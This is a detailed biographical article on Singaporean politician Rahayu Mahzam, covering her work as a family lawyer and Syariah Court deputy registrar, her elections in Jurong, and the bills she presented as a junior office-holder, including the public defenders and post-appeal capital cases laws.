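# Rahayu Mahzam: from family lawyer to Singapore's Minister of State for Digital Development and Information

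## Who is Rahayu Mahzam, and what did she do as a lawyer?

Rahayu Mahzam (born 21 July 1980) is a Singaporean lawyer and politician. She belongs to the People's Action Party (PAP), Singapore's governing party, and entered Parliament in September 2015. Since May 2024 she has been Minister of State in both the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) and the Ministry of Health, and she kept both posts in the July 2026 reshuffle. She sits for Jurong East–Bukit Batok, a Group Representation Constituency (GRC), where voters elect a team of MPs that includes at least one from a minority community. Before she took office she was a family lawyer, and for two years she was Deputy Registrar of the Syariah Court, which hears Singapore's Muslim divorces. Mahzam is her father's name, not a family name, so the short form of her name is Rahayu.

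### Where a Minister of State stands

Despite her title, Rahayu is a junior office-holder and does not head a ministry. Every Singapore ministry has a minister in charge, who sits in the Cabinet, and most also have one or more junior office-holders, who are MPs too. Career civil servants under a permanent secretary do the daily work. *The Cabinet* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office's list of appointments as of 27 July 2026, names Josephine Teo as Minister for Digital Development and Information and Ong Ye Kung as Minister for Health. Rahayu assists both ministers. She is not on the list because Ministers of State sit outside the Cabinet.

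The Cabinet is responsible for all government policy, so a plan that Rahayu announces in Parliament is the government's plan, and outsiders can rarely tell how much of it is hers.

The ladder has five main rungs. The Parliament of Singapore's *Ms Rahayu Mahzam*, her official profile, dates her climb to the middle one.

| Rank, lowest first | When Rahayu held it |
|---|---|
| Parliamentary Secretary | September 2020 to June 2022 |
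| Senior Parliamentary Secretary | June 2022 to May 2024 |
| Minister of State | since May 2024 |
| Senior Minister of State | – |
| Minister | – |

Rahayu has always served two ministries at once since May 2021. Murali Pillai, an MP on the same constituency team, also served two. NUS Law (2025), the law faculty of the National University of Singapore, listed him as Senior Minister of State for Law and Transport, one rank above her.

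### Law school and the missing years

Rahayu began her law degree in 1999. In 2016, she wrote a letter to her younger self, *Rahayu Mahzam, politician and practising lawyer*, which goes back to the last day of Orientation Week, just before classes started. None of her close friends had chosen law. She found some subjects hard and decided early on that she was probably not a good student. Looking back in the letter, she disagrees, saying that she learned differently from the others and sometimes needed longer with the books.

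She graduated in 2003. The faculty's alumni list puts her in the Class of 2003, as does the profile printed with her letter. The Parliament of Singapore's *Rahayu Mahzam*, a CV published after her first government appointment, gives 2002, which looks like a mistake.

Her call to the Bar, which lets a lawyer appear in Singapore's courts, is usually dated to 2004, though her parliamentary CVs leave it out. Neither the CVs nor the profile with her letter lists an employer for the years from 2004 to 2008. She may have worked at another firm then, but that is a guess.

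### Heng, Leong & Srinivasan

According to most biographies, Rahayu joined the law firm Heng, Leong & Srinivasan in January 2008 to work on civil litigation (lawsuits between private parties) and family law. Mothership's *Almost Famous* (2019), an interview with her on a Singapore news site, calls her employer "a small local law firm". The firm also handled property sales, mortgages and leases, according to a colleague's page on its website, Heng, Leong & Srinivasan's *Amy Cheah*.

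The profile accompanying Rahayu's letter lists her specialities as matrimonial and probate matters. Matrimonial work covers divorce and what the couple must then settle, including the home, savings, maintenance and where the children will live. Probate work involves getting a court's authority to collect what a dead person owned, pay the debts and pass on the rest. For a Muslim estate, the family also needs an inheritance certificate, in which the Syariah Court names the heirs and states each one's share.

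A lawyer with Muslim clients moves between two court systems, because the Syariah Court handles their divorces but they may need the civil Family Justice Courts for maintenance or for a protection order against a violent relative. In *Speech by Senior Parliamentary Secretary, Ministry of Health and Ministry of Law*, an address for the Syariah Court's 65th anniversary in November 2023, Rahayu Mahzam recalled that when she practised, lawyers had to file their papers at the court in person. People without a lawyer had to take leave or find childcare to do the same. The court introduced online filing for inheritance cases in 2021 and for divorces in 2022.

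Outside the firm, she volunteered legal help. The Parliament of Singapore's *Rahayu Mahzam*, a CV from when she was 35, mentions legal clinics organised by the Muslim Converts' Association and seats on two Law Society committees, one for Muslim law practice and one for public awareness of the law.

Her rank at the firm is not entirely clear. Some biographies say she was a partner from January 2008, which would be quick for someone who joined the Bar in 2004, but the evidence from the time starts later. The CV from when she was 35 lists her as "Partner", and so do The Straits Times' *DPM seeks people's support as many more years are needed* (2015) and the candidate profiles published with it that August. By the time of her 2016 letter, she was an "Associate Director", a title Mothership also used in 2019.

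The most likely explanation is that the firm changed its legal form. On its website, the firm now calls itself an LLC, which in Singapore means a limited law corporation, a company that has directors instead of partners. If the firm incorporated at about that time, Rahayu's title would have had to change even if her work did not. But an associate director usually ranks below a full director, so the new title may also have reflected a smaller role, as she had just become an MP. It seems safe to say that she was a partner in August 2015, but it is unclear whether she had been one since 2008.

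### Deputy Registrar of the Syariah Court

In 2013 Rahayu left practice to join the Syariah Court, where she had been filing papers. The court opened on 25 November 1958, when, according to her anniversary speech, more than half of Muslim marriages in Singapore were ending in divorce. Until then the kadis, the officials who registered Muslim marriages and divorces, had not pressed couples to reconcile or asked why they were parting. The new law let a kadi register a divorce only if both spouses consented, and sent every contested case to the court. Rahayu said in the speech that the divorce rate fell to about 25% to 30% over the next five years, partly because couples now talked with a Muslim social case worker before divorcing.

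Much of that design survives. Guy Ghazali (2024) describes the process in *Closing Address by Mdm Guy Ghazali, Senior President, Syariah Court*. A couple first attends a marriage counselling programme. If one spouse still wants a divorce, that spouse files an originating summons, the document that starts the case. The first step in court is mediation, and if the couple settles everything there, the case ends with a consent order.

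If the spouses do not settle, the case goes to a pre-trial conference. According to the Syariah Court's *Pre-Trial Conference*, the registrar or deputy registrar runs this meeting and directs each spouse to file the affidavits (sworn written statements) and other papers that the judge will need. If a settlement looks possible after all, the case goes back to mediation. Neither spouse gets a hearing date until both have done what the court directed. The LAB Syariah Court Practice Group (2023), a group at the government's Legal Aid Bureau, also places the conference between failed mediation and the hearing. The court's judges, who have the title of President, conduct the hearing itself.

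A deputy registrar in this role sees people while their papers are incomplete and they are still quarrelling. One common obstacle is a spouse who refuses to divorce. The court may then appoint two hakam, religious scholars who act as marital conciliators, one for each side. They try to reconcile the couple. If they fail and both hakam think the marriage should end, they can pronounce the divorce themselves.

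Money is the other obstacle. A paper from the Muslim law committee on which Rahayu had once sat describes one case (Law Society of Singapore, 2017), though nothing connects her with the case itself. The wife said she had learned of her divorce, which had not gone through the Syariah Court, only after asking her lawyers to run a search. In September 2012 she applied to the court for nafkah iddah (maintenance for the waiting period after a divorce), mutaah (a consolatory payment to a divorced wife) and a share of the couple's property. The court heard her application in August 2013. It awarded her the two payments, to come out of the husband's share of the proceeds of their flat, but refused to divide the property because it read the statute as allowing this only where the divorce itself had come before the court.

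These accounts describe current court procedure, which differed in some details from 2013 to 2015. For example, counselling became a legal requirement only through a 2017 amendment. How well the counselling programme works depends on the measure. Rahayu said in her speech that over 33,000 couples went through it from 2004 to 2016, and that almost half the marriages were saved. Ghazali gives a lower figure for 2021 to 2023, when on average 35% of those who registered did not go on to file for divorce, though they had not necessarily reconciled. The figure is probably lower in part because counselling is now compulsory, so the programme includes couples who have already made up their minds.

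Rahayu was probably the court's only deputy registrar. The Parliament of Singapore's *Administration of Muslim Law (Amendment) Act 2017* (2017) replaced "the deputy registrar" with "a deputy registrar", which suggests that the older law provided for only one. The Ministry of Culture, Community and Youth's *Serving the community through the administration of Muslim family law* (2018) also refers to a single deputy: when the registrar, Animah Abdul Gani, retired in January 2018, "the current deputy registrar" succeeded her and one new deputy filled the vacancy. If Rahayu was the only deputy, she was the second most senior officer in the court's registry. It was a job for someone with experience. When the Singapore Judicial Service (2024) advertised for judicial officers to work at the court, it asked for at least seven years of litigation or similar work. By 2013, about nine years had passed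 since Rahayu was called to the Bar.

The post seems to have shaped her political goals. The Straits Times reported in August 2015 that she wanted to help troubled families and at-risk youth because of the many people she had met at the court, some of whom were struggling to make ends meet. She said that, if elected, she would work on laws affecting families and young people, and on better programmes for broken families, especially in housing.

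### Mediation, and the return to practice

Rahayu's CVs also list her as an accredited Associate Mediator with the Singapore Mediation Centre. A mediator helps two sides reach a settlement but, unlike a judge, cannot impose one. According to the centre's *Mediation Skills Assessment Accreditation (MSA)*, candidates today qualify through a training course followed by a day of assessment, with three role-played disputes, a written reflection and a 75-minute paper.

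A pass counted for more before 1 July 2015. Since then it has earned only the title of Accredited Mediator, and the centre invites only the strongest candidates to interview for its panel of Associate Mediators. Rahayu's CV listed her as an Associate Mediator by the time she was 35. She turned 35 three weeks after the change, so she most likely qualified under the older, easier rule, but her CVs do not give the date of accreditation that would confirm this.

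The title of Associate Mediator also does not show that she mediated any disputes, because the Singapore Mediation Centre does not guarantee cases to the people on its panel. The centre draws them from many walks of life, and its list of Associate Mediators includes a counsellor, a magistrate from Brunei and an in-house lawyer at the Land Transport Authority. The title can have a different meaning elsewhere. In the scheme described in the Law Society of Singapore's *Law Society Mediation Scheme Handbook 2017* (2017), an Associate Mediator assists a Senior Mediator in disputes over more than S$250,000.

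Her court work is just as hard to trace. A brief search found no reported judgments that name Rahayu as counsel. This is weak evidence about how much she did, since family cases often end in an agreement, which leaves no judgment to report. According to Ghazali, a third of divorce filings at the Syariah Court in 2023 ended at the mediation stage. In *International Women’s Day Edition* (Leow, 2021), an interview for her old school's student newspaper, Rahayu said that practising law taught her to organise her thoughts, speak in public, argue for other people and negotiate solutions.

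She left the Syariah Court at the start of August 2015 and returned to Heng, Leong & Srinivasan. The Straits Times called the move a prelude to politics, and on 20 August the PAP introduced her as a candidate. She was an MP for almost all of her second spell at the firm, as Singapore MPs without a government post can hold another job. In her 2016 letter, written during this period, she tells the first-year student that she will one day take up a "career" (her quotation marks) that she did not expect, and will sometimes ask what she has got herself into. According to her CV from the Parliament of Singapore (2022), she was a family lawyer until September 2020, when she became a Parliamentary Secretary.

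## How did she enter Parliament, and what did she do as a backbencher?

Rahayu entered Parliament at the general election of 11 September 2015, as one of five PAP candidates for Jurong GRC. In a GRC, each party puts up a full team, voters choose one team, and the team with the most votes takes every seat. Each MP then looks after one ward, but the official result covers the whole constituency. The PAP usually puts a senior minister, known as the anchor minister, at the head of a team that includes newcomers. In Jurong the anchor was Tharman Shanmugaratnam, then Deputy Prime Minister and now President of Singapore.

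The government defends GRCs as a way to guarantee seats for minorities, while critics say they also let untried candidates enter Parliament behind popular ministers. In some GRCs, each team must include a Malay candidate, and in others, a candidate from the Indian or other minority communities. *Jurong GRC*, a results page on a Singapore elections website, shows that Jurong was in the second group in 2015. Tharman, who is of Tamil descent, met the requirement, so the PAP could legally have run there without a Malay candidate, and the minority rule does not explain Rahayu's place on the team. But Halimah Yacob, the MP whose ward she took over, was also a Malay woman, and the party had few of them.

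### From volunteer to candidate

Rahayu began volunteering in 1997, the year she turned 17, helping with youth debates at the Malay Youth Literary Association (4PM). According to her 2015 CV from the Parliament of Singapore, by the time she became an MP she had sat on the boards of the Singapore Muslim Women's Association and the National Library Board, served on a committee reviewing censorship, and worked as a volunteer probation officer. She had also joined the supervisory panel of the Feedback Unit, through which the government collected the public's views.

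This work brought her to the party's notice. Yaacob Ibrahim, then the minister in charge of Malay-Muslim affairs, was among the first to spot her and encouraged her to help MPs in their constituencies, she told Mothership in 2019. She worked for Hawazi Daipi in Sembawang and Masagos Zulkifli in Tampines. She then attended "teas", the PAP's informal interviews with possible candidates, over several years, ending with a meeting with Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong.

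The party first asked her to stand in 2011, and she declined. Tham (2024), in *PAP's Rahayu Mahzam an 'accidental politician'*, quotes her as saying she had reservations because she was only starting to volunteer at Meet-the-People Sessions, where residents bring their problems to their MP. Goh (2024), in *Stereotypes, expectations*, adds that she talked it over at home before refusing. When the party asked again before the 2015 election, she had spent two years at the Syariah Court, and she accepted.

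Rahayu calls herself an "accidental politician". The description is fair in that she did not seek a candidacy, and she told Mothership that she had never thought of politics as a career option. But her entry was gradual, since she had four years to reconsider after the first offer and had served on several government bodies. The PAP often recruits this way, by approaching people it has already watched at work.

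### The 2015 result

The PAP team won 95,228 votes in Jurong, or 79.3% of the valid vote, against 24,869 for Singaporeans First, a small opposition party. The Prime Minister's team won a slightly smaller share in Ang Mo Kio GRC, which *Ratings*, a ranking on the same elections website, lists as 78.6%.

Rahayu took no credit for the win, telling Mothership that the team owed much of its popularity to Tharman and Halimah. She gave no rally speeches during the campaign. She gave her first the next year, when she spoke for Murali Pillai at a by-election in Bukit Batok.

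The election results support her view. In 2011, before she joined the team, the PAP took 67.0% in Jurong and about 60% nationally, a lead of some seven points for Jurong. In 2015 the party's national share rose to 69.9%, according to MustShareNews' *PAP Forms Govt With 61.24% Of Votes, But Loses Sengkang GRC*, and Jurong's lead over the national share widened to a little over nine points. Even if the two newcomers, Rahayu and the oncologist Tan Wu Meng, accounted for all of that increase, they would have added only two or three points in a contest the PAP won by almost 59. In a press comment reported by the Singapore Management University (SMU, 2011), the law academic Eugene Tan similarly thought that the groundwork of Tharman and Halimah would make Jurong hard for the opposition to win, even though three of the five PAP candidates that year were new.

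A GRC result cannot show what voters thought of Rahayu herself. She had more to prove in her own ward, Bukit Batok East, which Halimah had left because the party wanted her in a new team at Marsiling–Yew Tee GRC. Many of the ward's grassroots leaders, the volunteers who help an MP run local activities, cried when Halimah told them she was leaving. Rahayu compared herself to a stepmother arriving after a much-loved mother. She said she did not know whether she would ever replace Halimah, but she wanted to build on what Halimah had started.

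### Five years on the back benches

A backbencher is an MP of the governing party who holds no government post. Backbenchers can question ministers, speak on bills and sit on committees, but they must follow the party on most votes. After the 2015 election, the PAP held 83 of the 89 elected seats, so the government did not depend on any single backbencher. Backbenchers had influence mostly through the issues they raised and the groups they joined.

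In her maiden speech, Rahayu brought up the tudung, the headscarf that many Muslim women in Singapore wear, as she does herself. Her 2020 CV from the Parliament of Singapore lists the causes she took up after that: people with special needs, youth development, the position of women, and relations between Singapore's races and religions. She also joined other women MPs in proposing more support for young families. The CV, which is meant to present her favourably, does not link any of these causes to a change in the law. According to the CV, her work with volunteers helped her ward, Bukit Batok East, become one of eight recognised dementia-friendly communities in Singapore.

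Outside the chamber, she did much committee work. In 2016 she chaired the committee for Malay Language Month and opened that year's festival at the National Museum (Rahayu Mahzam, 2016, *Speech by Ms Rahayu Mahzam*). By 2020 she was vice-chairman of the panel overseeing REACH, the successor to the Feedback Unit, and led a youth mentoring scheme for the Malay/Muslim community. Two of her other assignments were more about making rules.

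### Formula milk

In May 2017 Singapore's competition regulator reported that makers of formula milk were pushing up retail prices by spending heavily on research and marketing. Prices had risen 20.3% to 39.3% since 2012, according to a survey cited in NutraIngredients-Asia's *Singapore government to clamp down on infant formula health claims* (2017). Koh Poh Koon, a junior minister for trade and industry, announced a taskforce with a year-end deadline. Its members included Amy Khor, two senior paediatricians and two backbenchers, Sun Xueling and Rahayu. Koh said the two MPs' views would be particularly valuable because both were mothers of young children.

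The government had already settled the main lines of the plan. The Ministry of Health's *Response to Competition Commission of Singapore's Recommendations on Formula Milk* set out changes to the rules on advertising, labelling and imports, more public education, and stronger support for breastfeeding in hospitals. The reasoning for the rule changes was economic. Without health claims or flattering pictures on tins, parents have less reason to believe that a more expensive brand is better, and makers have to compete more on price. Easier imports would give parents more brands to choose from.

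An existing code of ethics restricted the marketing of formula for babies under six months. According to the Singapore Food Agency's *Regulations concerning milk to be reviewed*, the regulator would extend the code to babies up to 12 months old and prohibit health claims and images that promoted formula over breast milk. The new labelling rules went out for public consultation on 10 November 2017. The agency's *Proposed Amendments to the Food Regulations* records that the consultation closed on 15 December with seven comments. The labelling rules were therefore still a draft two weeks before the taskforce's deadline.

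It is hard to tell how much Rahayu contributed to the result. The ministries had drawn up the plan before Koh named the taskforce's members, so its job was mostly to carry the plan out, and the MPs were probably there to report how parents would react.

### The committee on online falsehoods

Her other assignment led to a much more disputed law. In 2018 Parliament appointed ten members to a select committee, a temporary group that examines one subject, to study deliberate online falsehoods and recommend how Singapore should respond. Parliament's *Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods* lists Rahayu alongside two Cabinet ministers, K. Shanmugam and Desmond Lee, and Pritam Singh of the opposition Workers' Party. The committee held eight days of public hearings that March. It considered 169 written submissions and heard 65 witnesses, according to Parliament's *Report of the Select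 Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods*.

All ten members agreed in the final report that the falsehoods were a real and serious problem and that the government needed new powers against them. The bill that followed in 2019 became the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act, which lets ministers order people and platforms to correct or take down false statements of fact when the ministers judge this to be in the public interest. Tong (2019), in *Second Reading Speech by Senior Minister of State for Law*, told Parliament that the bill closely followed the committee's findings and recommendations.

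Rahayu therefore helped to prepare for the law. The committee was unanimous, but the Workers' Party voted against the bill, largely because it gave these decisions to ministers instead of the courts. Singh had agreed that there was a problem and that legislation should be part of the answer, but his agreement did not extend to who should hold the power. Rahayu, one of eight PAP members on the ten-member committee, had no such difference with the government. This was her first substantial work on internet regulation, a subject she would return to in office.

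### Her views in 2019

Rahayu gave the fullest account of her views as a backbencher in her Mothership interview, about a year before she joined the government. Only three of Parliament's 13 Malay members at the time were women.

On workplace discrimination, she accepted that employers do sometimes discriminate by race, but thought that genuine cases might be rare. She said an employee who has been passed over may blame race because it explains everything and spares them from facing a real shortcoming. She admitted that it was "very hard to tell sometimes". If employees cannot tell whether race was the reason, people counting the cases cannot tell either, so her view that genuine cases might be rare was a guess. To deal with real and persistent discrimination, she wanted a better mediation process and "more teeth" for the existing regulations.

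She also asked Malay employees who need time for prayers to explain this to their colleagues instead of assuming they will object, and said that a little effort over food lets everyone eat together. This mediator's approach works best when colleagues have goodwill, and helps less when an employee's manager has already refused.

The tudung was a harder issue for her because the government did not let Muslim nurses and police officers wear one with their uniforms. Faisal Manap, a Workers' Party MP, had pressed the matter in Parliament, and Masagos, one of the MPs Rahayu had once volunteered for, had rebuked him for being strident. Rahayu called the issue important but potentially divisive. She said that speaking in Parliament was one way to raise it and that people were also working on it behind the scenes.

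She concluded from this that some problems need rules, because rules shape behaviour and push people in the right direction. For others, she said, "laws or policies may not necessarily be the best", and the tudung might be one of them. She seems to have meant that people accept a change more readily once they are used to it than when Parliament forces it on them.

That worry is reasonable where the obstacle is public attitudes. It applies less well to the tudung, because a uniform policy stopped nurses from wearing one, and only a policy change could fix that. The government changed the policy for public healthcare staff in November 2021. Her preference for quiet persuasion may still have been the right tactic, since the government acted after years of closed-door discussion with Muslim leaders.

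She was blunter about the presidency. In 2016 Parliament amended the constitution to reserve a presidential election for a community if none of its members had held the office for five terms. The 2017 election was reserved for Malay candidates, and Halimah, the only one to qualify, became President without a vote. Many Singaporeans resented this. Rahayu said she believed in the reasons for the change, but also that "we lost some ground" and that the party would have to live with it, which was unusually candid for a backbencher in a tightly disciplined party. She also readily agreed that the PAP needed more Malay women, and said the difficulty was finding suitable people willing to stand.

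### The elections of 2020 and 2025

Rahayu stood again in the 2020 election, although she had offered to step down beforehand for family reasons. Tharman wanted to keep her and, according to Goh, told her, "It's a marathon."

The team then beat Red Dot United, a new opposition party, by 91,846 votes to 31,260, a majority of 60,586. These official totals, from Elections Department Singapore's *Statement of the Poll after Counting the Ballots* (2020), include overseas votes. Some biographies give the majority as 61,666, which is about a thousand too high. Another figure in circulation, 60,501, probably leaves out the overseas votes. Rahayu received her first government post that September, which ended her time as a backbencher.

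Tharman resigned in 2023 to run for President, and a 2025 review of electoral boundaries broke up Jurong GRC before the next election. Bukit Batok East joined areas from three single-member seats in the new Jurong East–Bukit Batok GRC, according to Mothership's *PAP line-up for Jurong East-Bukit Batok GRC includes Grace Fu* (2025). Tharman's old ward, Taman Jurong, went to a different GRC. Grace Fu, the environment minister, led the new team, which also included Murali. Petir, the PAP's own magazine, reported in *Grace Fu leads a dedicated Jurong East-Bukit Batok GRC team* (2025) that when Fu was asked about Tharman's popularity, she said it would be very difficult for anyone on the team to replicate.

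Elections Department Singapore's *Statement of Poll* (2025) gives the PAP 99,692 votes and Red Dot United 30,342, a majority of 69,350.

| Election | Constituency | PAP votes | Opposition votes | PAP share | PAP share nationally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Jurong | 95,228 | 24,869 | 79.3% | 69.9% |
| 2020 | Jurong | 91,846 | 31,260 | 74.6% | 61.2% |
| 2025 | Jurong East–Bukit Batok | 99,692 | 30,342 | 76.7% | 65.6% |

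In 2025 the team ran 11 points ahead of the PAP's national share without Tharman, which suggests that the party's strength in this part of Singapore did not rest on him alone. The comparison is imperfect because the boundaries had moved and both Fu and Murali brought voters from seats they had won on their own. Rahayu has fought all three of her elections in a team of five, so she has never won a seat on her own. Xie Yao Quan, who joined the Jurong team five years after her, stood alone in the new Jurong Central seat in 2025.

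## What did she do in her junior posts from 2020 to 2024?

Rahayu spent almost four years assisting ministers in three ministries. According to her Parliament of Singapore profile, she became Parliamentary Secretary for Health on 1 September 2020 and took on a second post, in Communications and Information, on 15 May 2021. On 13 June 2022 she left Communications and Information, joined the Ministry of Law, and was promoted to Senior Parliamentary Secretary for both Health and Law. She held those two posts until 15 May 2024.

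Much of her public work in these years was explaining policies that others had settled before she arrived. She also co-chaired two bodies concerned with women. One was the Conversations on Women's Development, a series of discussions that led to a government White Paper in 2022, and the other was an alliance against online harassment.

### Health

She held her post in Health the longest, but what she did there is the hardest to determine. Her 2022 CV from the Parliament of Singapore describes her as "involved in" two taskforces, one on child and maternal health and one on mental health, while listing her as co-chair of other bodies. A CV would normally include a chair's title, so she was probably an ordinary member of both taskforces.

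In Parliament she answered questions for the ministry. When the MP Ng Ling Ling asked for more palliative care and less stigma around dying, Rahayu replied that the government was encouraging people to talk about dying, according to Petir's *ICYMI, here are some of Parliament’s greatest hits this week and why*. She also helped present bills. In March 2024 the Minister for Health opened the debate on changes to the Infectious Diseases Act, meant to let the government match its measures to the seriousness of an outbreak. Rahayu then presented the amendments on operations and enforcement in her *Opening Speech for Second Reading of the Infectious Diseases (Amendment) Bill* (2024).

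### Digital access

Her 13 months at the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI) included one Committee of Supply, Parliament's yearly debate on each ministry's budget. In her *Speech by Parl Sec Rahayu Mahzam at the MCI Committee of Supply* (2022), given on 4 March, she said everyone should have internet access, keep learning digital skills and be able to recognise dangers online.

She told Parliament that 98% of households already had broadband, and that 99% of those with children under 15 had a computer. Two schemes for low-income families had helped more than 34,000 households since 2020, almost double the number before the pandemic.

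Skills were the larger gap. The SG Digital Office, which the government had set up at the height of the pandemic, had trained over 130,000 older people in basics such as using a smartphone and helped 11,000 hawkers, who run Singapore's food stalls, take electronic payments. A Muslim charity, the Rahmatan Lil Alamin Foundation, held similar classes with 20 mosques, and Rahayu had talked with participants at one of them.

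These figures count the people a programme reached, which is easier to measure than what they can now do. In the ministry's 2021 survey, only 76% of Singaporeans felt comfortable using digital technology, although nearly every home had a connection. Rahayu said the ministry was revising the survey to learn how well people could perform essential digital tasks.

She also spoke at length about public libraries, which she knew from serving on the National Library Board. Plans for the libraries included braille and sensory books at a new library in Punggol, and small outposts in offices, parks and eating places where people could read the digital collection.

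She used the Malay part of the speech to tell the story of Mohd Afiq, the founder of an online tool for designing virtual games. Addressing Malay speakers was a recurring part of her work. Two years later, in her *Second Reading Speech (In Malay) on the Criminal Procedure (Miscellaneous Amendments) Bill* (2024), she restated the principles that K. Shanmugam, the Minister for Law, had just set out.

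### The Sunlight Alliance

Rahayu co-chaired the Sunlight Alliance for Action with Sim Ann, a Senior Minister of State. MCI launched the alliance in 2021 to raise awareness of online sexual harassment and help victims deal with it. Such alliances bring officials, companies and community groups together to work on one problem.

By March 2022 the alliance had 48 members. It was studying how common online harms were and how they affected people, especially women and girls, but had not yet published its findings. It had held a webinar for parents and worked with the courts and the Singapore bank DBS on a hackathon to find ideas for safer online spaces. It also planned a website with advice.

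This work may help victims know where to turn, but it cannot make a platform take down an image. Rahayu acknowledged in her budget speech that legislation was "a critical safety net", and Josephine Teo, the minister, announced new codes of practice for online safety in the same debate. Rahayu emphasised the "street smarts" people need to avoid new risks, which fits her 2019 view that laws are not always the best way to change behaviour. Her CV still listed her as the alliance's co-chair after she left the ministry. She returned to the subject in 2024, when much stronger legal tools were expected.

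### Bills at the Ministry of Law

Her work at the Ministry of Law is easier to follow because she took whole bills through Parliament. She moved three bills on behalf of Shanmugam, with whom she had served on the committee on online falsehoods. For each, she opened the second reading, which is the debate on the bill's principles, and answered MPs' questions.

| Bill | Second reading | Who moved it | What Rahayu presented |
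|---|---|---|---|
| Public Defenders | 1 August 2022 | Rahayu | The whole bill |
| Post-appeal Applications in Capital Cases | 29 November 2022 | Rahayu | The whole bill |
| Family Justice Reform | 8 May 2023 | Shanmugam | Changes to court procedure |
| Moneylenders (Amendment) | 22 November 2023 | Rahayu | The whole bill |

The most technical bill, on moneylenders, let licensed lenders share borrowers' details with other approved credit bureaux. Previously, they could check a borrower only with one designated bureau, whose reports did not give a full credit history. Rahayu said in *Second Reading Speech by Senior Parliamentary Secretary Rahayu Mahzam on the Moneylenders* (2023) that people could therefore hide debts and borrow too much.

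### Lawyers for people who cannot pay

The Public Defenders Bill created a government office to defend people who were charged with crimes and could not afford a lawyer. The Ministry of Law's *Establishment of the Public Defender’s Office with the introduction of the Public* (2022) dates the bill's introduction in Parliament to 4 July 2022, three weeks after Rahayu joined the ministry. Shanmugam had announced the policy in April, after two years of consultation with lawyers, so Rahayu had little or no part in designing it.

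The government had long held that the state should not pay to defend accused people, since the police had investigated them and prosecutors had reviewed the decision to charge. In her *Second Reading Speech by Senior Parliamentary Secretary, Mdm Rahayu Mahzam, on Public* (2022), Rahayu said this had been the right balance at the time but had shifted "in today's Singapore", though she said little about what had shifted it.

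Her practical case for public defenders was stronger. A ministry study had found that people whose households had less than S$950 a month per member could not afford a lawyer, and that those with less than S$1,500 struggled to pay for one even to plead guilty. The government would raise the income limit for aid from S$950 to S$1,500, extending cover from roughly the poorest 25% of households to the poorest 35%. The existing scheme, run by the Law Society's charitable arm, also depended on how many private lawyers were willing to help, so full-time public defenders would make aid more certain.

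Rahayu spent almost as long on the risk of abuse. She cited Hong Kong, which had spent S$217 million on legal aid in 2016, and repeated Shanmugam's story of aid recipients abroad who turned up in Rolls-Royces. Applicants in Singapore would have to show that they were poor enough and had reasonable grounds for a defence or needed a lawyer to plead guilty. Anyone who lied about their means would risk a fine of up to S$5,000, six months in prison, or both. The bill also excluded some offences, including those under ten laws on matters such as gambling, organised crime and terrorism.

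The Chief Public Defender reports to the Minister for Law, so the state employs the lawyers on both sides of a criminal case. Rahayu promised that the office would still have professional independence. For charges with heavier penalties, a board including at least two private solicitors would judge whether the case deserved aid. The minister's powers to intervene, as she described them, also favour the applicant, because the minister can have aid granted to someone who fails the tests. The Public Defender's Office opened on 1 December 2022.

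### Last applications from death row

Her second bill dealt with prisoners who have lost every appeal against a death sentence and then go back to court, often shortly before the execution. In *Parliament passes law to spell out how death row inmates can file*, Tang (2022) connects the bill with the case of Nagaenthran Dharmalingam, a Malaysian drug trafficker. He lost his appeal in 2011, filed several more challenges, and was hanged in April 2022.

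Under the bill such a prisoner needs the Court of Appeal's permission before filing anything further, such as a request to postpone the execution. In her *Second Reading Speech by Senior Parl Sec, Mdm Rahayu Mahzam, on Post-Appeal* (2022), Rahayu listed what the court must consider:

- whether the prisoner could, with reasonable diligence, have produced the material earlier
- whether the prisoner delayed after obtaining it, and why
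- whether the required documents arrived on time
- whether the application has a reasonable prospect of success

The court could still give permission to a prisoner who did not satisfy these points, but it had much less freedom to do so if it had previously found that the prisoner had abused the court's process.

Several lawyers told TODAY, in a report carried by Malay Mail (2022), that the bill would make the process more efficient without infringing prisoners' rights. But a few thought it set too high a bar when a life was at stake, and some feared that fewer lawyers would take these cases for free.

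Pritam Singh, the Leader of the Opposition, asked Rahayu about a prisoner whose first lawyer had missed an argument that a new lawyer noticed. He also asked why the court "must not" give permission to a prisoner who had abused its process, instead of being left to decide. According to Tang's report, she answered that the court could still give permission if certain requirements were met. For these prisoners, that meant evidence they could not reasonably have produced before.

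Her answer does not help the prisoner in Singh's example, because the missed argument had been available all along. Only a prisoner with no finding of abuse could ask the court to use its general discretion. Singh still thought the bill regulated the process better, and said his party would have opposed it only if it had excluded new evidence or arguments.

Rahayu told Parliament that the bill did "not affect access to justice", as prisoners could still file applications. They can, but an application does not always stop the execution. In the High Court judgment *Masoud Rahimi bin Mehrzad and others v Attorney-General*, Hoo (2025) explains that the authorities may execute a prisoner while an application is pending if the court has found an earlier abuse under the new rules and has not given the prisoner permission to proceed.

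Halimah Yacob signed the law as President in December 2022. The Government Gazette's *Post-appeal Applications in Capital Cases Act 2022* (2023) lists its commencement date as 28 June 2024, six weeks after Rahayu left the ministry. That September, 31 prisoners asked the High Court to declare parts of the law unconstitutional. Singapore executed five of them before the hearing in January 2025. Four of the five had unsuccessfully sought permission under the new procedure. Justice Hoo Sheau Peng struck out the challenge in February.

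Law students at the Singapore University of Social Sciences (SUSS) also asked Rahayu whether penalties for drug trafficking should depend on harm and culpability instead of quantity. They asked too about the implications of repealing Section 377A, the law against sex between men, while keeping the definition of marriage. SUSS's *Governance and the Rule of Law in Singapore’s Criminal and Family Justice* (2023) reports these questions but not her replies. One student said the session had helped her appreciate the reasons for keeping the current drug penalties, which suggests that Rahayu defended them.

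### Family justice

Of the bills Rahayu worked on, the Family Justice Reform Bill was the closest to her old profession, family law. She presented the half on court procedure. K Shanmugam, the Minister for Law, moved the bill and presented the first half, on unpaid maintenance (Shanmugam, 2023, *Second Reading Speech by Minister for Law K Shanmugam on Family Justice*). Sun Xueling, a Minister of State, spoke on support for divorcing families.

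The maintenance half of the bill probably owed more to her earlier work. Shanmugam traced it to the White Paper on women's development, which followed the discussions she had co-chaired. Between 2017 and 2019, people had made about 2,700 applications a year to enforce maintenance orders. The bill created officers who could obtain financial records to help the court distinguish former spouses who could not pay from those who refused to. The new process also covered orders made under Muslim law, as the opposition MP Dennis Tan told the House in *On the Family Justice Reform Bill* (2023).

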